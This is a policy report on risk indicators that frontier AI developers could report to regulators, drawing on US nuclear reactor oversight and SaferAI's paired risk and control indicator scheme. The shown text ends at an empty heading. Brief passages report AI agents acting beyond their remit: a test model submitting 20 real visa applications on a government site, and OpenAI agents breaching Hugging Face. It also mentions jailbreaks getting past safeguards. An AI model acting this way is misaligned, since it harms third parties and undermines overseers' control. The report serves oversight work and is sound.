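# Key risk indicators that frontier AI developers could report to a regulator

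## What a risk indicator is and what a regulator would use it for

A key risk indicator is a number that an organization collects on a schedule because it tends to change when risk changes. Banks and airlines use such indicators. Operators of American nuclear reactors send a set of them to their regulator every quarter, and thresholds set in advance determine when the regulator steps in. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent duty. They could report many indicators, including how often their models' safeguards against misuse fail, how often they withdraw models after release, how many serious incidents and security incidents they have, how heavily they use their own models in their work, and how many employees raise safety concerns.

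A regulator needs risk indicators partly because it has too few staff to follow everything developers do. On September 21, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director of the office, which will oversee some of the richest companies in the world. Even with twenty people, the office couldn't read every technical document those companies produce or sit in on every release decision. Each quarter, its staff need to know whether risk at any of the companies is higher than it was three months ago and, if so, where to look.

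### Indicators, exposure and thresholds

An indicator, in the broad sense, is any defined measure that a developer reports on a schedule or after an event.

Take a city that licenses two delivery companies and worries about their vans. Company A had six crashes last quarter and Company B had four, so A looks worse. But A's vans drove two million miles and B's drove half a million. That makes three crashes per million miles for A and eight for B. The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity by which one divides a count to get a rate:

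rate = number of events ÷ exposure

For an AI developer, the exposure might be the number of requests users send to a model, or the number of hours AI agents run without supervision. If an indicator leaves out exposure, a fast-growing company will look more dangerous every quarter, even if each request is as safe as before.

The number of crashes is a lagging indicator because it measures harm or failure that has already happened. The share of vans with worn brakes is a leading indicator because it rises before the crashes do. Leading indicators give a regulator time to act, but only if they predict the harm. Worn brakes are well known to cause crashes, but there is no comparable record for most of the numbers an AI developer could report, so a regulator would partly have to assume that those numbers predict harm.

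Lagging indicators have a different weakness, because they can change by chance alone. If a fleet averages two crashes a quarter and the crashes are independent of each other, it will have four or more in about one quarter out of seven even if its drivers behave no differently. An inspector who visited every time the count doubled would therefore make many unnecessary visits. Counts are even less useful for very rare harms. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A quarterly count of such incidents would stay at zero until one happened, which is too late for a warning. So a regulator concerned with catastrophe has to rely on leading indicators and on smaller failures, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm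 but did not.

The last term is the response threshold, a value at which the regulator or the company must take a specific step, with both the value and the step set in advance. For example, the city might decide that once 5% of a company's vans are overdue for a brake check, an inspector visits within two weeks.

### Three tests for an indicator

A proposed indicator is worth a regulator's time if a developer can collect it routinely, the regulator can compare it across firms, and someone can set a threshold for it that triggers a response.

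Routine collection comes first because a regulator can't see a trend without it. If a company starts logging how often its AI agents leave their test environments only after a scandal, it has no earlier figures for comparison, and nobody can tell whether the problem is getting worse. A fixed schedule also stops a company from choosing to measure itself in a good month.

Indicators are hard to compare across companies. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, which was meant to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A company could count this as one incident or twenty, and could assign it to the second or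 third quarter, when the applications were filed, or to the fourth, when the public heard about it. Two honest companies could choose differently, and a regulator who ranked them on the results would be comparing how they keep records. The fix is for every company to use the same written definition, counting rule and measure of exposure.

An indicator also needs a threshold, set in advance. Without one, the regulator has little to do with a reported number except file it. If the number looks bad, the regulator must first argue with the company about whether it is high, while the company has a product launch to protect. Settling that question is much easier before a worrying number is reported.

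When crossing a threshold can trigger an inspection, a company has a reason to keep its number down, and the easiest way may be to look less hard for problems. A van company that stops asking its drivers about small scrapes will immediately improve its record. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely will find more misbehavior than a rival that barely checks. This is a reason to choose indicators that are hard to lower without lowering the risk, and to ask questions when a figure suddenly improves. The regulator should still have thresholds, because without them it would act on whatever happened to be in the news.

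### Numbers, event reports and documents

People in AI policy often use "reporting" for three quite different things.

Companies report periodic numbers, such as crashes per million miles, on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Even the figure for a quiet quarter is informative.

A regulator receives an event report when something happens that is bad enough to meet a legal definition. The report can describe a single failure in detail, but a regulator can't infer much from a quarter with no reports. It may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that what happened fell outside the definition. In 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident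 Reporting Regimes* by the think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union.

Descriptive documents explain how a company intends to manage risk or what it found when it tested a model. The most important is the safety framework, a company's published account of which dangers it looks for and what it will do about them. A framework is useful for holding a company to its commitments, but it describes a plan, which can stay the same even as the risk grows substantially.

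The categories overlap. A regulator can count event reports and get a number, and a framework may contain thresholds. But a law can require many documents without giving anyone a measure to track over time.

### Who already has to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and they define these developers in nearly the same way. Under California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*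 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May before the bill became law, use the same two figures.

As of early December 2026, the regimes stand as follows:

- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 1, 2026, as Center Forward (2026) records. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
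- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new office, which sits inside the Department of Financial Services, has opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 before the duties to publish a framework and undergo outside audits begin, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The state's emergency management agency receives the reports.
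- The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Its stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission has had power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.
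- The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer describes the process for doing so as still under design.

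Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* appeared in September 2026. All three state laws allow a state agency to accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of certain state duties. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting.

### Plenty of paper, few numbers

In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which means they focus on documents and events. None of the three requires every developer to calculate a common list of figures in the same way and file it each quarter.

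Some provisions come close to requiring indicators. All three laws require regular summaries of risk assessments of developers' internal use of their own models, usually every three months. That schedule suits an indicator, but the laws don't specify what to measure, so two companies can file summaries with no figures in common. California must also publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on January 1, 2027, and New York must do the same starting a year later. Because the information in these reports will be anonymized and aggregated, they may show whether incidents are increasing across the industry, but not which companies are having them.

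California requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but lets each developer choose its own. The thresholds have some force because a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. However, a regulator can't use them to compare developers. The Illinois amendment went further on format by requiring developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form. That would help a small office process the summaries, but it wouldn't make incompatible measurements comparable.

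In its findings, the California legislature said that not all developers report consistently, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law made reporting mandatory, but it standardized the headings companies report under much more than the measurements they report.

There is a decent argument for stopping there, at least for now. AEI favors starting with mandated transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with such fast-moving technology. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may be trivial for every model next year, and a statute that names the test would then require companies to report a useless score indefinitely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence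 behind them, and government bodies verify the claims.

The argument is strong against fixing capability tests in law, but much weaker against requiring companies to report counts, such as how many models they withdrew last quarter or how many safety concerns their staff raised. These measures do not go out of date when a better model appears. An agency could also keep the definitions in guidance that it revises each year, without amending the statute.

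The federal proposals would not obviously change this. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft Great American AI Act would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those in California and New York, and would add regular outside audits under CAISI. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the state laws into federal law and then bar states from setting different rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Audits could make reported figures more trustworthy, but developers would first have to be required to report them.

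New York's office may have the most room to do that. The RAISE Act lets it prescribe the form of the disclosure statement that every large developer must file. But developers renew that statement only every two years unless something material changes, which is far too infrequent to show a trend. The more promising routes are the Act's provision for rulemaking and the annual report, due from 2028, in which the office can recommend changes to the law. Funding is also available, because the Act charges the office's running costs to the developers it oversees.

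## Reactor performance indicators in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American commercial reactors, has a list of figures that every operator calculates in the same way and files each quarter. The state AI laws have no such list. The NRC's list is part of the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which started nationwide in April 2000.

Before then, the NRC relied much more on its own judgment of each plant. *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016) harshly criticizes the results. Its author followed the agency for years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In the 1970s reactors got an A, B or C, and because C meant "acceptable", no reactor could fail. Three Mile Island had B's shortly before its partial meltdown in 1979. The next system used 1, 2 and 3, with 3 again meaning acceptable, and gave each reactor a new score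 only about every two years. A reactor with poor scores could be put on a watch list, but this led to little beyond closer monitoring. Dresden, in Illinois, was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

### From a quarterly filing to a response

Each operator calculates its figures every quarter and submits them to the NRC, which reviews the data and posts the results on its website, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page lists 17 indicators in seven areas of safety and security that the agency calls cornerstones. The indicators include emergency shutdowns, leaks of cooling water, and the share of emergency staff who have taken part in drills.

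Operators report these indicators voluntarily, according to the NRC's *Plant Summaries*, but all of them do so. If an operator stopped, the NRC would presumably inspect it more, because part of the inspection program exists to cover areas where the agency has no indicator.

Inspectors also check that the submitted figures are correct. The NRC issues few fines under the ROP, but it still uses them for some offenses, including willful misreporting.

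Fixed thresholds then determine the color assigned to each figure. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines green as performance within the industry's normal range. White means performance is outside that range but acceptable, with a minimal loss of safety margin. Yellow means the loss of margin is significant, but the plant still meets its safety objectives. Red means the loss of margin is unacceptable, although the NRC still expects some margin to remain before the public faces undue risk.

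The NRC gives inspectors' findings the same four colors, based on how much risk each problem added. It uses both sets of colors to place each reactor in one of five columns in a table called the Action Matrix. The current rules, in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), date from May 14, 2026.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All indicators and findings are green, apart from any white findings that the operator identified itself | The standard inspections that every reactor gets |
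| 2 | One or more white results | An extra inspection to review the operator's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | A larger inspection, in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends, and a public meeting with a senior regional official |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | A wide-ranging inspection, an outside review of the plant's safety culture, a meeting with the NRC's commissioners, and written commitments that the operator must meet before the reactor can leave the column |
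| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

The first four columns follow almost mechanically from the colors. Column 5 is a judgment, and no particular count of reds leads to it.

Two rules make the response hard to avoid. If an indicator turns white but recovers before the extra inspection, the NRC issues a white finding in its place, so the operator can't escape the inspection by waiting for a better quarter. NRC staff also need approval from the agency's top staff official to depart from the response the column prescribes, and that official must tell the commissioners.

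### Unplanned scrams, worked in full

A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown. The plant's protection system can trigger one automatically, or an operator can trigger one by hand. Scrams are a safety feature, but each one disturbs the plant and relies on equipment that might fail, so more scrams mean more chances for something to go wrong.

The indicator is a rate. The exposure is the number of hours for which the reactor was critical, meaning that its chain reaction was sustaining itself:

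value = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters

The NRC chose 7,000 hours because that is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity, so the indicator is roughly the number of scrams in a typical year. It turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0, and the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators* shows the same thresholds.

Suppose a reactor had 2 unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours. Its value is 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.75, which is green. Another reactor had 4 scrams in 7,900 hours. Its value is 4 × 7,000 ÷ 7,900 = 3.54, which is white, and the NRC will carry out an extra inspection. A third reactor was down for repairs for half the year and had 2 scrams in 4,000 hours. Its value is 2 × 7,000 ÷ 4,000 = 3.5, which is also white, although it had the same number of scrams as the first.

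A reactor that runs most of the year crosses the first threshold on its fourth scram in a year. Lochbaum records that Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey did so in the second quarter of 2016. A reactor that runs for 7,900 hours in a year would need 7 scrams to reach yellow and 29, or one every twelve or thirteen days, to reach red.

Chance has some effect on numbers this small. If a reactor averages one scram a year and its scrams are independent, it will have four or more in about one year out of fifty. In a fleet of a hundred such reactors, about two would turn white each year by chance alone. That is tolerable because a white result leads only to an inspection.

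The industry's more serious objection was that the count includes scrams that operators trigger by hand. Some of its representatives feared that an operator facing a developing problem might hesitate to shut the reactor down, knowing that it would count against the plant. In response, the NRC tested a replacement for six months. It kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams, and fixing that would have made the indicator more complicated to report. The concern remains, and it applies to any indicator that counts the use of a safety measure.

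### How the NRC set the thresholds

The NRC based the threshold between green and white mostly on the industry's past performance. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, supplied charts of the worst value each plant had recorded on each indicator. The NRC then picked a round number that kept about 95% of plants in the green. It considered the average plus two standard deviations, but a few plants with very bad values would have raised that threshold and made it easier for every plant to stay green.

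The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't use the 95% rule for unplanned power changes, which are sudden adjustments of more than 20% of full power. It set that threshold at the industry average plus one standard deviation, using data from 1995 to 1997. In March 2000, after reviewing more data, it tightened the threshold from 8 to 6.

A white result is therefore a much stronger sign that a plant is unusual than that it is dangerous. The NRC set the thresholds from past performance and then checked them against risk models. It found that a plant right at the threshold would add less than one core-damage accident per 100,000 years of operation.

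This method also needs a large enough group to compare. The worst 5% of about a hundred reactors is about five reactors, but 5% of half a dozen frontier AI developers is less than one company.

#### The yellow and red lines

The NRC used probabilistic risk assessment to set the higher thresholds where it could. This method models the combinations of failures that could damage a plant's reactor core and adds up their probabilities. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

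Analysts raised the scram rate in each model and measured the change in core damage frequency. The yellow threshold was the scram rate at which that frequency had risen by 1 in 100,000 per year, and the red threshold was the rate at which it had risen by 1 in 10,000 per year. The analysts used seven of the NRC's own simplified models and six from operators, and NEI supplied results from another twelve.

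The NRC could not use the models alone to decide that 1 in 100,000 should be the point at which it gets seriously involved. The agency concedes that it has no clear numerical definition of unacceptable risk. It took the figure from its guidance on permanent changes to a plant, reasoning that bad performance left uncorrected amounts to a permanent change. That reasoning is sensible, but it is a policy argument that the NRC had to make before the models could be useful.

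The approach failed for several indicators. Sometimes the core damage frequency barely changed even when analysts changed the indicator a great deal, and sometimes no risk data connected the two. In those cases, the NRC used existing legal limits or professional judgment, or left out the higher lines. Only 6 of the 17 indicators have a red line. The highest line is yellow for another 7 and white for the remaining 4.

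Unplanned power changes are one of the indicators that cannot be rated worse than white. The NRC regards them as a leading indicator of more serious trouble, and in its early tests they were among the indicators that best matched its own view of which plants were doing badly. But it had no way to convert the number of power changes into an amount of risk. An indicator can therefore be good at identifying troubled plants without giving a regulator a basis for a severe response.

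#### Core damage frequency against drill scores

Five of the six indicators with a red line cover safety systems such as emergency power and cooling water. Their values are estimated changes in core damage frequency. They turn white above 1 in a million per year, yellow above 1 in 100,000 and red above 1 in 10,000. If a plant's emergency generators score 2 in a million, their condition adds about two core-damage accidents per million years of operation. A regulator can compare that with the score for the cooling pumps at a different plant because both measure risk in the same unit.

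The indicator for emergency drills is the percentage of tasks that staff get right over two years. The tasks are to classify a simulated emergency, notify the authorities in time, and recommend steps to protect the public. The indicator turns white below 90% and yellow below 70%. A plant that scores 95% is preferable to one that scores 85%, but nobody can say how much safer it is.

The NRC openly describes how it set the 90% line. Its staff reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that plant staff had succeeded at every task the inspectors hadn't complained about. That gave 51 failures in about 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96%. The NRC staff then used the square root of the success rate as the standard deviation, which they calculated as 9.7 percentage points, subtracted it from the success rate, and rounded up to 90%. They set the yellow line three standard deviations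 below the success rate, again rounding up.

The NRC acknowledges that this may not be rigorous. It isn't, because the square root of a percentage is not its standard deviation. If attempts were independent, the success rate of an average plant making 120 attempts over two years, about the number the NRC expected, would have a standard deviation of a little under 2 percentage points. Ninety percent would then be more than three standard deviations below average, so an ordinary plant would hardly ever fall that low by chance. Failures probably cluster within a bad drill, which would make the real spread wider. Even so, the 90% threshold is much more lenient than the NRC's reasoning suggests. The expert panel that approved it thought 90% was a suitably high standard, and that was probably the deciding factor.

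A plant could also get a good drill score by sending the same well-rehearsed team to every drill, without learning how other staff would perform. The NRC therefore added another indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in drills, with a white line at 80%. It had no usable historical data for this indicator, so it proposed a lenient threshold and tested it. Some NRC inspectors thought the threshold was too lenient to be meaningful.

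An operator with a falling score can also schedule extra drills to raise it. This is the easiest way to improve the score, and it also makes the plant safer. The NRC considered capping the number of drills that count but decided against it because it wanted more practice.

### NEI 99-02 and disputed readings

Operators' figures can be compared only if all operators count the same way. They all follow a guideline called NEI 99-02, which NEI and the NRC wrote together and NEI publishes. It defines the terms and explains how to calculate and report each figure.

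When an operator and the NRC read a definition differently, either can raise the dispute as a "frequently asked question". NRC staff and industry representatives debate the draft question in one or more public meetings, and the NRC approves an answer. From then on, the answer applies to every plant, and it goes into the next edition of the guideline.

A 2026 question about the Hatch plant in Georgia shows how fine the distinctions can be. An automatic power reduction left the reactor just short of the 20% change that counts as an unplanned power change. Operators then held it between about 78% and 82% of full power to allow for the buildup of xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and makes power drift. At the bottom of that range, the reactor was more than 20% below full power. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports the industry's position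 that the later drift should not count. The NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* notice shows that the status of such questions was on the agenda again in July.

This is a lot of effort over one event at one plant, 26 years after the indicator came into use, but common definitions require roughly this much effort. "A change of more than 20%" seems hard to misread, and it is far more precise than "a safeguard failure" or "a serious incident".

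### Davis-Besse and the record since 2000

The system's worst test came early, in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure cooling water.

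The plant's indicators had given no warning because none of them measured the condition of the lid. The closest was the indicator for cooling-water leaks, which turns white when leakage exceeds 50% of the plant's permitted limit. Water seeping through a cracked fitting can cause severe damage over several years while leakage stays well below that level.

The NRC describes the indicators as a sample of performance, to be used together with inspection, and doesn't claim they would catch such a problem. It expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning. It describes inspection as the part of the ROP that provides greater depth and breadth. But NRC inspectors were on site at Davis-Besse while the corrosion was under way and didn't catch it either, so a regulator that uses both indicators and inspection can still miss a problem that neither covers.

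Davis-Besse was also one of 17 reactors on which the NRC tested the new indicators before the ROP began. The agency checked whether the indicators matched the ratings that its senior managers had already given the reactors. The managers had rated four of them "average", including Davis-Besse. The indicators generally distinguished the poor plants from the superior ones, but they were less effective with those in the middle.

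Those ratings look worse in hindsight. *Reactor Performance* (2024), a table from the anti-nuclear advocacy group Beyond Nuclear, gives each reactor's average Action Matrix column from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The fleet average is 1.22, and 90 of the 106 reactors average 1.30 or below. Davis-Besse averages 1.76 and ranks 103rd. The two reactors at Point Beach, also "average" in the NRC's test, rank 100th and 104th. Callaway, which the managers considered superior, ranks 84th, behind several reactors that had been on the watch list. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska ranks last, at 2.28.

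So the NRC had checked its indicators against opinions that were not a reliable guide to the next two decades. The column averages combine indicators with inspection findings and include the years after each problem came to light, so Davis-Besse's poor rank can't show that anyone had notice of the corrosion. The averages do show that the system separates reactors, since most spend nearly all their time in Column 1 and a small group repeatedly receives more attention.

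The indicators are now very rarely non-green. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, finds that the average number of non-green indicators per year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All the non-green indicators in 2015–2024 involved sudden disturbances of plant operation, such as scrams, so the indicators for other areas, such as drills, leaks and radiation exposure, stayed green at every reactor for ten years.

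Operators may have become very good at all of these, or the thresholds may have become too easy to meet. There is evidence of improvement. King finds that scrams since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the ROP's first five years, despite a slight recent rise, and that events which brought a plant measurably closer to core damage have fallen by about 60% over 25 years. The NRC has kept its criteria for those events fairly steady, so looser counting is unlikely to explain the drop. But if the fleet has improved that much, a threshold that identified the worst 5% of plants in the 1990s no longer identifies any, and a plant could perform much worse than is now normal and still be rated green.

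Lochbaum, a frequent critic of the NRC, noted a similar ambiguity in 2016. Under the previous system, nearly two reactors a year began shutdowns that lasted more than a year while operators fixed accumulated safety problems. Only two did so in the ROP's first 16 years. That could mean that the NRC had become less demanding, or that clearer expectations led operators to fix problems sooner. He leaned toward the second explanation and judged the ROP far superior to everything before it.

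### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has been revising the ROP under pressure from the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 to reduce the burden on operators. It originally planned to start with the indicators. Geary (2025), in *Summary of the Performance Indicator Public Workshop Held on June 5, 2025*, records that staff raised the possibility of cutting the link between some or all indicators and the Action Matrix. Those indicators would then have guided inspectors without triggering anything by themselves. Industry representatives liked the idea of making better use of existing data, but warned that figures for the NRC cost more to produce because they need more checking than those they already share within the industry.

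The overhaul didn't happen. According to King, staff concluded soon after starting that replacing the whole set would not bring the benefits they had expected, partly because the NRC already had access to plenty of plant data. They decided to review indicators one at a time from January 2026. NEI has since asked the NRC to drop the indicator for scrams with complications and the index for safety systems, whose values are in units of core damage frequency.

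The NRC had already replaced one indicator, which tracked how reliably a plant's warning sirens worked, with one that tracks whether emergency facilities and equipment are ready for use. The siren indicator was losing its purpose as local authorities moved to the national system for public alerts.

The Action Matrix has changed more. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' January 26 decision that several white results together would no longer place a reactor in Column 3. White findings that operators identify themselves no longer count toward a column, although inspectors still follow them up. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added the new rules to the inspection manual on May 14.

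There is a good case for the change on self-identified findings, because it removes a penalty for searching thoroughly for problems. The change to white results is more troubling. Four indicators, including unplanned power changes and scrams with complications, have no threshold above white, so they can no longer move a reactor past Column 2, however bad they get and however many turn white together. Several mild warnings at once were arguably the most useful information these indicators could provide, but they now have much the same effect in the matrix as a single one.

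On March 25 the NRC's commissioners also approved inspection changes that, together with earlier ones, cut direct inspection hours by 38%, the largest change since the ROP began. The changes eliminate the separate procedure for verifying indicators and move its main elements into other inspections. King's reasons for this are that inspectors had found few violations with the procedure and that very few of the errors would have changed a reactor's column. The new procedures took effect on July 1, according to the timetable in Benney's summary.

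King argues that fewer inspection hours are needed because non-green indicators, scrams and serious events have all declined. Better performance is a legitimate reason to inspect less, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the NRC's long-standing position that indicators are acceptable because inspection covers what they miss. If green indicators justify less inspection, the agency is relying on them for the kind of assurance they failed to provide at Davis-Besse.

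In *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the commissioners allow staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly, and require them to assess the combined effect of all the changes, with a target date of December 2028. Until then, the regulator still receives the 17 indicators every quarter, and crossing a threshold still triggers a response.

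## The SaferAI proposal for paired risk and control indicators

The NRC could connect only some of its thresholds to an amount of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers make that connection for every serious risk they identify. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and the framework borrows heavily from aviation and nuclear power.

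A developer starts by choosing a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed. Ideally, it expresses this as a probability and a severity per year, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If the developer can't sensibly quantify the severity, it can describe the harm in words and quantify only the probability. One of the paper's examples is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

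Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. The Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. No regulator had done so for AI when they wrote, so they wanted developers to publish their own tolerances in the meantime. A developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't see that level.

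Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a disaster directly, so SaferAI's proposal uses two kinds of indirect measure. Its key risk indicators (KRIs) track only the danger itself, for example through a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Its key control indicators (KCIs) measure how well protections work, for example by the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold. Once a model crosses the KRI threshold, its developer must meet the KCI threshold or stop development until it can.

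### How two of the numbers determine the third

Suppose that if criminals had free use of a certain model, there would be a 4% chance per year of a cyberattack that caused more than $500 million in damage. Suppose also that the developer's protections would stop such an attack three times out of four. Then:

remaining risk = risk without protections × chance that an attack gets through = 4% × 25% = 1% per year

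If the tolerance is 1%, a model with an unprotected risk of 4% needs protections that work at least 75% of the time. If a regulator lowers the tolerance to 0.5%, the protections have to work at least 87.5% of the time. If the best available protections work only half the time, a 1% tolerance rules out any model whose unprotected risk is above 2%.

This reasoning holds whenever risk rises with capability and falls with protection, even though real risks don't multiply this neatly. Campos and colleagues expect the last case to be the most common, because few protections work against the gravest risks. A developer that wants to stay within its risk tolerance therefore mostly has to limit how capable its models become.

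### The Cybench example

The paper illustrates the scheme with invented figures. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, its developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade for how well a company protects its models from theft. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

To justify a risk threshold such as a 60% benchmark score, a developer would first need to know how much a model with that score would help real attackers. The best evidence would come from a trial in which some hackers had the model and others didn't, but such trials are expensive and can't include foreign intelligence services. The alternative is to ask experts. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage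 points. Unlike most benchmarks, one built from such tasks would be tied to a real-world risk.

The developer would then need to know how many groups would attack, how often, and how much a successful attack would cost. Finally, it would need evidence of how much security level 3 reduces the chance of the model being stolen, compared with level 2.

In this example, security against theft would not stop a criminal who uses the model through the developer's own product and gets around its safeguards with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it should have refused. The developer could therefore fully meet level 3 and still exceed the 1%.

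The wider scheme deals with this by using KCIs for three types of protection:

- Containment KCIs cover access to the model itself, including theft. Where no continuous measure exists, the authors would use security levels, checked by outside auditors.
- Deployment KCIs cover misuse and accidents once people are using the model. The examples are a score on a jailbreaking benchmark and the number of jailbroken interactions per month.
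- Assurance KCIs cover positive evidence that a model is safe even though it has dangerous capabilities. The example is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given standard of accuracy.

The last type was largely hypothetical. According to the SaferAI proposal, as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated a process that could give strong assurance about a large language model.

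SaferAI also acknowledges that the numbers are weak. In a footnote to the Cybench example, it concedes that such links between capability and risk remain hard to establish. In the conclusion, it adds that current methods can't rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. The scheme is therefore a good description of what a developer would have to know, but no developer knew it when the proposal was written.

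### Attempts to put numbers on the links

SaferAI has since tried to supply some of the missing evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to get from a benchmark score to a claim such as 90% confidence that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

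Each of the nine models multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers got no real help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws.

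The experts' estimates are informed guesses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connects a benchmark score to any of the four factors. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and required about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

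For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. A regulator could hardly enforce a threshold that depends so heavily on who does the estimating.

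In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the language model predicting that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline. They advise against basing decisions on any of the exact figures.

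A bigger limitation for the SaferAI scheme is that the nine models omit safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined attackers can still jailbreak even the leading AI models. The authors suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would serve the same purpose as the 25% in the calculation above. Until someone estimates that chance, the nine models can be used to link a KRI to harm, very roughly, but can't be used to determine what KCI threshold would be enough.

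### How far companies have adopted the scheme

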